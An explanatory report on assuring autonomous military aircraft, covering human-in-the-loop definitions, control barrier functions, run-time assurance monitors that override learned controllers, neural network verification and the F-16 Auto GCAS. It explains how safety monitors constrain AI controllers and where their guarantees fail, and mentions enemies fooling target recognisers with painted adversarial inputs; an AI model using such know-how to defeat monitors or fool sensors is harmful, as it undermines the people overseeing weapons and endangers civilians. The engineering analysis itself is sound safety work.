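# Assuring autonomous AI in high-consequence military use: control theory, safety cases and what a state can establish for itself

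## What does it mean to assure an autonomous military system?

An autonomous military system is a machine that carries out a military task, such as flying a route or picking out a target, without a person directing each step. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will function as intended. Engineers have long assured airliners, railways and power stations, and much of what they learned applies to weapons too. But the newest weapons contain software that learns its behaviour from data, which the older methods were not designed for, and they have to work while an enemy tries to make them fail. A mistake can kill people whom nobody meant to attack, or give a rival state a reason to go to war.

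### Autonomy and the human role

The word "autonomous" fits a weapon's individual functions better than the whole weapon, because a designer can automate one function and leave the others to people. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, spent a year mapping autonomy in weapon systems and found it in mobility, targeting and intelligence. An armed aircraft might hold its own height and heading, navigate without satellite signals and recognise vehicles in a camera image, yet wait for a person before it fires.

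*Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published in War on the Rocks, defines the usual terms for a person's role in each function of a system. With a human in the loop, the machine works for a while, then stops and waits for human input. With a human on the loop, it performs the function by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in.

Official categories are similar but not identical. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense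 Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous, "on the loop" with operator-supervised and "out of the loop" with fully autonomous. The department classes operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, so a weapon that a person can abort may still be in that category.

A weapon can also change category while its hardware stays the same. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the US company Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly run a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each engagement, which puts a human in the loop. Anyone assuring such a drone has to know which mode it will fly in and what stops it from switching to another.

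*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the image of a loop suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. That seems right for a network in which a dozen programs shape what the operator sees before she decides. For a single function on a single aircraft, the terms still identify who can stop it. They do not state a legal rule, however. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) lists a US "human in the loop" requirement among the myths it aims to dispel. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

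### An example aircraft and its hazards

One example would be an armed uncrewed aircraft that escorts a crewed fighter. Its flight controller moves the control surfaces and sets the thrust. The controller is learned, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. A learned target recogniser labels objects in camera and radar data. A commander in the fighter or on the ground sets the task and the permitted area and authorises weapon use over a radio link.

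The example aircraft is invented, but similar aircraft are flying. In July 2026 an uncrewed YFQ-44A, part of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force states in its official release, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), that the decision to release a weapon stays exclusively with a human operator. In the same release, General Dale White adds that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously within limits that a pilot has set. Both statements can be true, because deciding to fire and carrying out the firing sequence are different functions. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October a fighter pilot gave the same type of aircraft high-level directives, which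 its onboard software interpreted and carried out. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft of this kind by 2032. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a second type has since fired a missile from an internal bay.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of use. The example aircraft has three that matter most:

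- It is on course to hit the ground.
- It has left its permitted area, perhaps across a border, where the other side may take its presence for an attack.
- It is engaging a protected object, such as an ambulance or a hospital.

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A dive that destroys only the aircraft on an empty hillside would also kill people if it happened over a town.

Safety and reliability are different properties. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) defines safety as freedom from harm, reliability as freedom from errors and failures, and security as freedom from harm from others. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to detect and attack enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s. Suppose a weapon of that kind never malfunctions and strikes every radar of the right type that it detects. If the enemy parks one of those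 radars beside a hospital, the weapon will strike there too, as its designers specified, so it is perfectly reliable but unsafe. An escort aircraft that fails to start on half of all mornings is unreliable, but on those mornings it does not itself harm anyone.

### The feedback loop

Control engineers describe an aircraft as one part of a loop. The plant is the thing they want to control, here the airframe and engine. Its state, written $x$, is the list of numbers that matter for its motion, such as position, speed and attitude. Sensors measure the state, always with some error. The controller takes the measurements and computes a command, $u$, such as a rudder angle or a thrust setting. The command alters the motion of the plant, the sensors take new measurements, and the cycle repeats, perhaps fifty times a second. As an equation,

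$$\dot{x} = F(x, u),$$

which means that the rate at which the state changes depends on the present state and the present command.

The notation is useful because it turns some hazards into arithmetic. Hobbs and colleagues take a wingman at position $(x_W, y_W)$ who must never come within 30 metres of a leader at $(x_L, y_L)$ at the same height. The rule becomes

$$\sqrt{(x_L - x_W)^2 + (y_L - y_W)^2} - 30 \geq 0.$$

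An aircraft's instruments can measure its height above the terrain and its distance inside a boundary, but no instrument can measure whether a vehicle is an ambulance. The aircraft has to infer that from pixels and radar returns, and most of the difficulty of assuring an autonomous weapon comes from this difference.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work of an autonomous system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Even a simple altitude reading involves inference, because a barometer senses air pressure and software derives altitude from it after correcting for the weather. If the correction is wrong, the flight controller may respond correctly to the altitude it is given while the aircraft is at a different one. The paper therefore analyses errors in the system's understanding of the world separately from decisions that would be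 bad even if that understanding were perfect.

### Four kinds of checking

Suppose the specification requires the example aircraft to stay at least 150 metres above the ground except when taking off and landing. Verification checks whether the aircraft meets that requirement, while validation checks whether it meets the need behind the requirement. If the fighter it escorts has to cross a defended valley at 60 metres, an aircraft that keeps to the 150-metre minimum passes verification but fails validation. Hobbs and colleagues phrase the two questions as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?"

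Assurance is the confidence that this evidence justifies. Certification is an authority's decision that the system meets a set of standards, so how much confidence a certificate justifies depends on those standards. Under commercial aviation's strict standards, designers must show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. The Pentagon asks for the probability of unintended engagements to fall to "acceptable levels" but gives no number.

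### Why learned components resist the usual method

Engineers gain confidence in ordinary flight software largely by tracing code to requirements. They write down what the aircraft must do, break that into detailed requirements for each part of the software, and write code to satisfy them. Reviewers can then check which requirement any line serves and which lines fulfil any requirement, and they treat a line that serves no requirement as suspect. Testers also check that their tests have exercised all of the code.

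A neural network can pass such an inspection without the reviewers learning anything useful. The program that runs it is short and multiplies the input by large tables of numbers, layer after layer. Every line can be traced to a requirement. But the network distinguishes an ambulance from a missile launcher using the numbers in those tables. There may be millions of them, all set by a training procedure. No engineer chose any one of them to satisfy a requirement, and none could say what would go wrong if it were zero. Reviewers also learn little from code coverage, since one photograph of a tree will exercise nearly every line of the recogniser's code.

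Better tools for looking inside networks would help, but they would not supply the missing requirement. Engineers use machine learning when they cannot write the rule down, and McDermid and colleagues observe that the objectives are then "not directly defined". Training examples take their place. If the training pictures contain no ambulances under camouflage netting, then in effect nobody has specified what the recogniser should do with one. McDermid and colleagues instead ask whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and they set performance and robustness requirements for the learned component as a whole. An authority might require that the recogniser mistake no more than one ambulance in ten thousand under stated conditions. Testers can gather evidence for a claim like that, although they still cannot trace it to anything inside the network.

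Of the example aircraft's two learned components, the flight controller is easier to assure. Researchers have proved properties of some neural controllers, though Hobbs and colleagues judge that the complexity of such systems often rules out rigorous guarantees. Run-time assurance leaves the flight controller's network unproven and adds a simpler, verified mechanism after it that changes unsafe commands before they take effect. This works because closeness to the ground is a condition on the aircraft's state, which the mechanism can compute. A similar mechanism to prevent strikes on ambulances would have to recognise ambulances, the same ability that is in doubt in the other learned component.

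Older safety engineering is still useful for autonomous systems. McDermid and colleagues insist that engineers must still look for single points of failure, and add new methods to the old ones.

### What war adds

London's Docklands Light Railway has run autonomous trains for years with a good safety record. McDermid and colleagues attribute this to its controlled surroundings, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and signals govern the traffic. A battlefield can't be controlled in this way. Designers can state the operating conditions for which they built a system, including places, weather, targets, opponents and communications, but they can't list in advance everything it will meet. McDermid and colleagues therefore think it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its intended domain. The definitions in the White House's *National Security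 Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) reflect the same concern. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", while robustness extends to circumstances outside the intended ones.

Assurance of a military system must also account for an enemy. The Pentagon's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor), decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain, as well as coding errors and human mistakes. A weapon that an enemy fools has therefore failed. In civil safety, engineers can often treat a rare fault as a matter of chance, but an enemy can cause one deliberately. An input that confuses the recogniser once in a million ordinary flights is a small worry in peacetime, but an enemy who discovers it can make it common by painting it on roofs.

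Jamming can also cut off human control. Bondar and Mande write in *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, that most uncrewed systems today depend on a continuous link to an operator for flying, navigating, identifying targets and firing, and become useless when electronic warfare cuts it. That is a strong military reason for autonomy, but also a reason to distrust the phrase "on the loop", because a supervisor who has lost the link can't intervene. The example aircraft's designers must decide in advance whether it breaks off or carries on if it loses contact halfway through an attack. The Pentagon requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its commander's limits to terminate the engagement or obtain further operator input, and without a link it can only terminate.

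Fielding nothing also carries risks. An escort that stays in its hangar kills no civilians, but it leaves the fighter crew unprotected. The Pentagon's directive says explicitly that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". A Pentagon memorandum of September 2026 on counter-drone weapons, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. Bondar and Mande go further, arguing that indefinite caution is not neutral because Russia already fields fully autonomous systems and learns from every engagement. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests, because earlier in the same paper they write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself, though Russia has come closest. Still, they propose experimenting in exercises that the United States controls,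 which would produce evidence. Urgency can justify accepting more risk, but it does not help anyone estimate how large that risk is.

### Proof, argument and judgement

Engineers can perhaps prove a good deal about how the example aircraft handles the ground and the boundary, where a hazard is a condition on measurable numbers, provided that the model of the aircraft is accurate and the sensors work. They can only argue that the recogniser will keep the aircraft from attacking ambulances in a future war. Test results, knowledge of the training data and limits on use can support that claim. Engineers usually present it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

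Assurance also depends on who is judging the evidence. People can be convinced by a proof only if they can check its assumptions, and by an argument from test data only if they can examine the data. A government that buys the example aircraft abroad, without the training data or the means to run its own trials, may hold an excellent safety case and be unable to tell it from a poor one.

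## What can control theory prove about an aircraft flown by AI?

Control theory, the mathematics of systems that respond to commands, can prove that the example aircraft will stay above a minimum height whatever its learned flight controller does. The proof depends on a model of how the aircraft moves, a measurement of its current state, and a run-time assurance mechanism that can overrule the controller. For a single limit, the mathematics is short enough to work through in full, and doing so shows which assumptions a buyer or certifying authority would have to check.

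### Why the constraint set is not the safe set

The 150-metre minimum height is the floor, and $z$ is the aircraft's height above it. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no limit now, which here means every state with $z \geq 0$. An aircraft ten metres above the floor and descending at 100 metres per second is in the constraint set, but no command can prevent it from reaching the floor a tenth of a second later, still descending.

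Control engineers therefore define safety by where the aircraft can go next. A set of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. A safe set is a forward invariant set that lies entirely within the constraint set, so an aircraft that starts there never breaks the limit. Hobbs and colleagues stress that a safe set depends on both the aircraft and its controller. A controller that pulls up gently has to begin earlier than one that pulls up hard, so its safe set is smaller. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the available control power. If the aircraft is above the floor but outside the kernel, no controller can stop it from eventually breaking the limit.

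Test flights cannot show that an aircraft will stay within a region forever. An engineer can prove it mathematically, because a moving object leaves a region only by crossing its edge. The mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that, under mild smoothness conditions, a set is invariant (motion that starts in it stays in it) exactly when the motion at every point of its edge runs inward or along the edge. The engineer can therefore check the direction of motion at the edge instead of predicting the whole flight.

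### The altitude floor, worked through

Let $v$ be the speed of descent, $u$ the commanded net upward acceleration (lift minus gravity), and $a$ the most that the aircraft can produce. Assume for now that the aircraft responds at once. Then

$$\dot{z} = -v, \qquad \dot{v} = -u, \qquad u \leq a.$$

If the aircraft is descending at speed $v$ and pulls up with its maximum upward acceleration $a$, it stops descending after $v/a$ seconds and loses $v^2/(2a)$ metres of height. With $v$ = 100 m/s and $a$ = 30 m/s², roughly a 4g pull with the wings level, the pull-up lasts 3.3 seconds and uses 167 metres. At 200 m/s it would use 667 metres, because the height lost grows with the square of the speed.

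Subtracting this distance from the height gives

$$h = z - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

the height that would remain at the bottom of the hardest possible pull-up. The safe set is every state with $h \geq 0$. (For an aircraft that is level or climbing there is nothing to subtract, and $h = z$.) Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, derive the same formula for any vehicle approaching a line it must not cross.

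Real aircraft take time to respond. If half a second passes before the pull-up begins, the aircraft descends another 50 metres and needs 217 metres in all. It may need more, because the learned controller may still be steepening the dive during that half-second. If the controller adds 10 m/s² downwards, the aircraft enters the pull-up at 105 m/s and needs 235 metres. A designer who knows the longest possible delay can subtract the extra distance from $h$ too. If the designer underestimates the delay, the proof applies to an aircraft that responds faster than the real one.

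### From a safe set to a rule about commands

To keep $h$ from falling below zero, an engineer has to know how the command affects it. The height shrinks at the rate $v$. The stopping distance shrinks at the rate $vu/a$, because pulling up slows the descent. Together,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{vu}{a} = v\left(\frac{u}{a} - 1\right).$$

Since $u$ cannot exceed $a$, $dh/dt$ is never positive during a descent. The aircraft can keep its margin or use it up, but cannot regain any until it has levelled out. At the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$, Nagumo's condition requires $dh/dt \geq 0$, which only the full pull-up, $u = a$, satisfies.

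A rule that applied only at the edge would be hard to use. The flight computer samples the state at intervals, and might find $h$ slightly positive in one sample and negative in the next. The control barrier condition applies throughout the safe set and tightens towards the edge:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin can shrink at a rate of at most $\alpha$ times its current value. After $t$ seconds it is therefore at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so if it starts above zero it stays above zero. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second, the margin takes at least 1.4 seconds to halve.

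Putting the expression for $dh/dt$ into the condition and solving for the command gives

$$u \geq a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).$$

For a descent at 100 m/s with $\alpha$ = 0.5, the rule works out as follows:

| Margin $h$ | Height above the floor | Smallest permitted $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 167 m | 30 m/s² (full pull-up) |
| 100 m | 267 m | 15 m/s² |
| 200 m | 367 m | 0 (steady descent allowed) |
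| 300 m | 467 m | −15 m/s² (the dive may steepen) |

A larger $\alpha$ delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With $\alpha$ = 2, the aircraft could hold its steady descent until $h$ was 50 metres, but would then have to move into a full pull-up within that remaining margin.

The right-hand side of the rule never exceeds $a$ while $h$ is positive or zero, so the aircraft always has some command that obeys the rule. A control barrier function is a function that yields such a rule and leaves at least one permitted command in every state of the safe set. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the general theory with cars in mind and showed how to combine such safety conditions with a controller's other goals in one calculation that runs while the vehicle moves.

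The requirement that a permitted command must exist is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues point out that some designs assume unlimited force, or assume that a vehicle can change velocity instantly, which would require unlimited force. Suppose a designer limits an aircraft's descent speed, in metres per second, to half its height above the floor in metres. An aircraft descending at 200 m/s from 400 metres above the floor is exactly at the limit, but it needs 667 metres to stop descending, so it will go through the floor. The rule may work well for a slow robot, so a demonstration with one would not reveal the mistake.

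### Switching to a backup controller

Run-time assurance puts this mathematics between the learned controller and the aircraft. In the simplest design, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, the mechanism is a switch. Its other parts are a backup controller that performs one simple manoeuvre, such as rolling level and pulling up, and a monitor that decides when to use it. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the monitor tries each command on the model before the aircraft receives it:

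1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor computes the state that the aircraft would reach one control step later.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the aircraft receives the backup controller's command instead.

Suppose the example aircraft is 170 metres above its floor, descending at 100 m/s, and the network commands no pull-up. The computer works in steps of a fiftieth of a second. One step takes the aircraft down to 168 metres, more than the 167 it needs, so the monitor allows the command. A second step would take it to 166 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller pulls up at 30 m/s². If the backup controller keeps control until the descent stops, the aircraft levels out 1.3 metres above the floor.

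This proof also goes step by step. If the monitor accepts a command, it has already checked that the next state is in the safe set. If it rejects the command, the backup controller keeps the aircraft in the safe set, because the set is invariant under that controller. An aircraft that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

If the switching mechanism returns control to the AI as soon as a proposed command passes the test, it may switch back and forth between two very different commands, which wears out actuators. Engineers can latch the switch so that the backup keeps control until some release condition holds, but this interrupts the AI's control for longer.

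Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to assure a backup controller. One is to verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic heavily. The other lets an unverified backup, even a neural network, propose escape paths, and has the monitor check each path by simulation. If the backup finds no new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. Both approaches can support a proof, but the second works only if the aircraft can fly the stored path.

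### Changing the command as little as possible

The barrier condition allows a gentler design. An active set invariance filter takes the learned controller's command, $u_{\text{des}}$, and finds the nearest command that obeys the rule:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \; \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h.$$

For the altitude floor, the filter needs no special software to find the answer. It compares the network's command with $a(1 - \alpha h/v)$ and passes on the larger. With a margin of 100 metres at 100 m/s, a command of 20 m/s² is unchanged and a command of zero becomes 15 m/s². A Simplex switch would have passed on the zero and waited to intervene. With several commands and several limits, the calculation becomes a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. It takes this form because the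 command enters the equations of motion of most vehicles linearly, so each limit rules out everything on one side of a straight boundary in the space of commands.

Hobbs and colleagues simulated both designs on a vehicle whose main controller accelerates at full power towards a wall. Both kept it from hitting the wall. The switch jumped from full acceleration to full braking, while the filter moved gradually from acceleration towards braking and kept the vehicle slightly further from the limit. The smoother response is attractive for an escort that has to hold formation near terrain, but it means the filter interferes earlier and more often.

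### Finding the safe set by simulation

The formula for $h$ was easy to find because the example reduced the aircraft's motion to two variables. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system flown on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Its model of the aircraft has eight variables: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the g-force the pilot feels. The model also includes the lag between commanding a load factor and getting it. Engineers can rarely write down a safe set for a model of that size. The standard method solves an equation over a grid of all possible states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit of this method at four or five variables, and the limit of a rival method based on polynomials at eight to ten.

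A known backup manoeuvre can avoid this problem. During the flight, the computer repeatedly simulates the manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and ends in a state already known to be safe, the present state is safe too.

To put this exactly, let $c(x) \geq 0$ describe the constraint set. Let $b(x) \geq 0$ describe the backup set, a small set of states such as level flight well above the floor. Let $\varphi(t, x)$ be the state that the aircraft reaches by starting at $x$ and following the backup controller for $t$ seconds. Over a horizon of $T$ seconds, define

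$$h_I(x) = \min\left\{ \min_{0 \leq t \leq T} c(\varphi(t,x)), \;\; b(\varphi(T,x)) \right\}.$$

This is the smallest margin anywhere along the simulated manoeuvre, including its end. The backup-set theorem, as Singletary and colleagues state it, has these assumptions:

- The backup set lies within the constraint set.
- An aircraft in the backup set stays there if it follows the backup controller.
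- The backup controller's commands never exceed what the aircraft can do.
- The equations of motion, the backup controller, $c$ and $b$ are all locally Lipschitz, meaning that they contain no jumps or infinitely steep changes.

The theorem then guarantees that the set of states with $h_I(x) \geq 0$ lies within the constraint set and is forward invariant under the backup controller. The set is therefore safe, even though nobody has written down its shape.

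If the aircraft starts in any state that passes the test and follows the backup manoeuvre for one second, its new state also passes. The rest of the simulated path still keeps to the limits and ends in the backup set, where the aircraft can stay for another second.

For the altitude floor, the lowest point of the simulated pull-up is $z - v^2/(2a)$, the same formula as before. The horizon has to be long enough for the pull-up to finish. A pull-up from 100 m/s takes 3.3 seconds. With a horizon of two seconds, the test would reject every descent faster than 60 m/s, because the simulated aircraft would still be descending at the end. Too short a horizon therefore makes the mechanism overcautious but not unsafe.

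A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup manoeuvre usually ends in a circle or a reversal of course. Singletary and colleagues use a 180-degree turn at constant height. The radius of a level turn is $V^2/(g \tan\phi)$, where $V$ is the airspeed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. If the example aircraft is flying straight at a border it must not cross, it has to begin its turn at least that far away, and further still to allow for the time it takes to roll.

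The level turn keeps the aircraft within the floor, the ceiling and the border at once. If a designer instead builds separate mechanisms for the ground and the border, they may command different manoeuvres at the same moment. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first. An aircraft using it might cross the border while climbing away from a hillside. That is probably the right choice for a civil drone, but with an armed aircraft it may create an international incident. Only an analysis of both limits together would reveal the conflict in advance.

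The choice of backup manoeuvre also determines how much freedom the learned controller has. In a lane-keeping example, Chen and colleagues found that a gentle backup policy gave a safe set noticeably smaller than the largest possible, while a more aggressive policy gave one almost that large. They also ran the method on a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, far too many for the grid method to handle. Simulating the manoeuvre took about 5 milliseconds and choosing the command another 28, so the computer could correct the quadrotor about 30 times a second.

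Most of that time goes on checking the barrier condition at many points along the simulated path. Singletary and colleagues avoid the check by blending two commands:

$$u_{\text{act}} = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{des}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\, h_I)}.$$

At the edge of the safe set, $\lambda$ is 1 and the aircraft follows the backup controller alone, which is all the proof requires. Far inside the set, $\lambda$ is close to zero. If $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre, the backup contributes 14 per cent of the command at a margin of 100 metres and 82 per cent at 10 metres. The blend sometimes alters harmless commands because it does not compute the smallest sufficient correction.

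### What the theorem takes for granted

All of these proofs apply to a model of the aircraft. They assume that the aircraft moves as the equations predict, that the computer has the aircraft's correct state, and that the simulation detects every violation. But a simulation checks the path only at a finite number of moments, and the path could dip below the floor between two of them. An extra margin can allow for such dips if the engineer can bound how fast the path changes.

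The same approach can cover measurement errors. If the altimeter may read ten metres too high and the measured descent speed may be 2 m/s too low, the aircraft descending at a nominal 100 m/s needs a further 17 metres of height. More general methods require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds, such as every wind up to a certain strength. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the backup method to systems that can only estimate their own state, and *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses continually updated estimates of uncertain quantities in the model. In every case, the guarantee covers only the errors that the engineers allowed for.

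An opponent's behaviour is harder to bound than the wind's. When Chen and colleagues apply the method to two aircraft that must keep a minimum distance apart, they assume that the other aircraft holds its heading, because the method handles malicious disturbance poorly. The theorem suits the example aircraft's limits on height and area well, because the ground and a border do not move. A guarantee that the aircraft will never collide with an enemy fighter would depend on how hard the fighter can turn.

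### Why the learned controller needs no proof of its own

The arguments above do not depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands. The Simplex monitor checks every command or replaces it, and the filter's output obeys the barrier condition for any input. The mathematical claim therefore covers any main controller, including a badly trained network, a random number generator, or a network that an enemy has altered, as long as the alteration does not reach the safety mechanism itself.

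The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, relies on this. People anywhere can upload programs and run them on small wheeled robots in an arena of about 12 by 14 feet. Verifying every program would be impractical, so the staff run each one through a filter built on control barrier functions, which keeps the robots from colliding.

Engineers can therefore retrain the example aircraft's flight controller every week without repeating the proof about the floor. They must still verify the model, the backup manoeuvre, the monitor and the switch, but these are simpler and change less often. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method for verifying them that splits the problem into contracts between components. For example, the altimeter's maker guarantees an error of at most ten metres, the filter's proof assumes the same figure, and a reviewer can check that the two match.

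Because the proof ignores the main controller, it gives no assurance of that controller's quality. If a network constantly tried to dive, the override would stay on permanently and hold the aircraft near its minimum altitude, safe from the ground but useless as an escort. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat run-time assurance as a supplement to some confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it. They also advise against it where a simple controller would do the job, since the mechanism adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyber-attack.

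### Verifying the neural network directly

The alternative is to prove something about the network itself. Much of the early work used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers had computed the best advice for each encounter and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory in certified avionics. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes the distance, direction and heading of an intruder and the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

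Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but infinitely many others lie between any two of those. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to cover them all. Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If an engineer knew which units were passing on their number and which were giving zero, the network would reduce to linear arithmetic. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible combinations, about a 2 followed by 90 zeros, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

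Reluplex avoids most of the combinations by postponing the choice. It searches for an input that would break the desired property, adjusting the numbers until they fit, and splits the problem into two cases only when the same unit needs repeated correction. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split on only about a tenth of the units and could resolve the rest by arithmetic. Any input the search finds is a concrete counterexample. If it exhausts every case without finding one, the property holds for the whole region.

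The researchers proved two properties on 42 networks, each stating that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. The proofs took about eight hours and three and a half hours of computing. Another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is far away, took 110 hours. The method proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on four. One further property was false for 35 networks. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were built to favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault lay in the requirement rather than the networks.

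The field has since grown considerably, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the tools now available. ACAS Xu is now one of thirty standard exercises. It has 186 problems and a total time limit of six hours, or less than two minutes per problem on average. Other exercises include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, and small versions of the transformer architecture used in today's large AI models. A new specification language can express properties involving several networks at once, which could help an engineer compare a retrained controller with its predecessor.

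These proofs also have weaknesses. They assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their rounding safeguards did not guarantee a correct result, and nine years later the competition's organisers still had to write special rules for borderline cases. The tools can also be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but when a tool claims that a property holds, the organisers usually have no independent answer to compare it with. They deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a correct one. The tool that came second, vibecheck, was written in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Such agents make powerful verifiers easier to build, and give a certifying authority more reason to ask for a second tool that works differently.

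Proving what a network will output also does not prove how the aircraft will behave. Even if the network advises "strong right", whether the two aircraft miss each other depends on how both move over the next minute. To prove that they will miss, engineers have to analyse the network and the equations of motion together. The 2026 competition includes problems of this kind, such as a neural controller for a simplified quadrotor, but the models have only a handful of state variables. Engineers also have to repeat the proof after retraining, because retraining changes the network's numbers. Run-time assurance is therefore the more practical basis for the example aircraft's floor and border. Direct verification can supplement it, for instance by showing that the learned controller will not keep triggering the backup in ordinary flight.

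Cameras make direct verification harder still. In one exercise, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. To make the problem manageable, researchers joined it to a second network that generates images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but a camera might deliver others. With the 138-million-parameter classifier, the tools try to prove that small changes to the pixels of a particular picture leave its label the same. For the example aircraft's target recogniser, such a proof would show that slight noise cannot make it label one photographed ambulance as a missile launcher. Engineers cannot extend the proof to ambulances in general because they have no mathematical description of every picture of an ambulance.

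## Have these guarantees held in flight, and where do they stop?

Run-time assurance has been in military service since September 2014, when the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system stops pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which developed it with the Air Force and NASA, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such accidents account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

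### Auto GCAS

The computer holds a digital map of the terrain. It repeatedly uses the aircraft's position, speed and known performance to predict the path the aircraft would take in one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull-up. The pilot keeps control as long as that path clears the terrain by a set buffer. When the path meets the buffer, the computer flies the manoeuvre, and it hands back control once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground. This is the simulated-backup method with a human as the main controller.

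In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student to recover as he passed 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time at 9,000. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin adds that the student came round during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, so the recovery was not entirely automatic.

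These altitudes fit the stopping-distance formula. A drop of 9,000 feet in ten seconds averages about 275 metres per second. A 5g pull gives a net upward acceleration of about 39 m/s², so stopping the descent takes roughly 960 metres, or a little over 3,100 feet, not counting the height lost during the roll.

Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers they would probably do so after a single unnecessary pull-up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various dive angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From their ratings, the researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother an alert pilot if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At the 2016 aircraft's rate of descent, it would lose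 about 400 metres in that time. The example aircraft has no pilot, so its designers could use wider buffers if the mission does not need very low flying.

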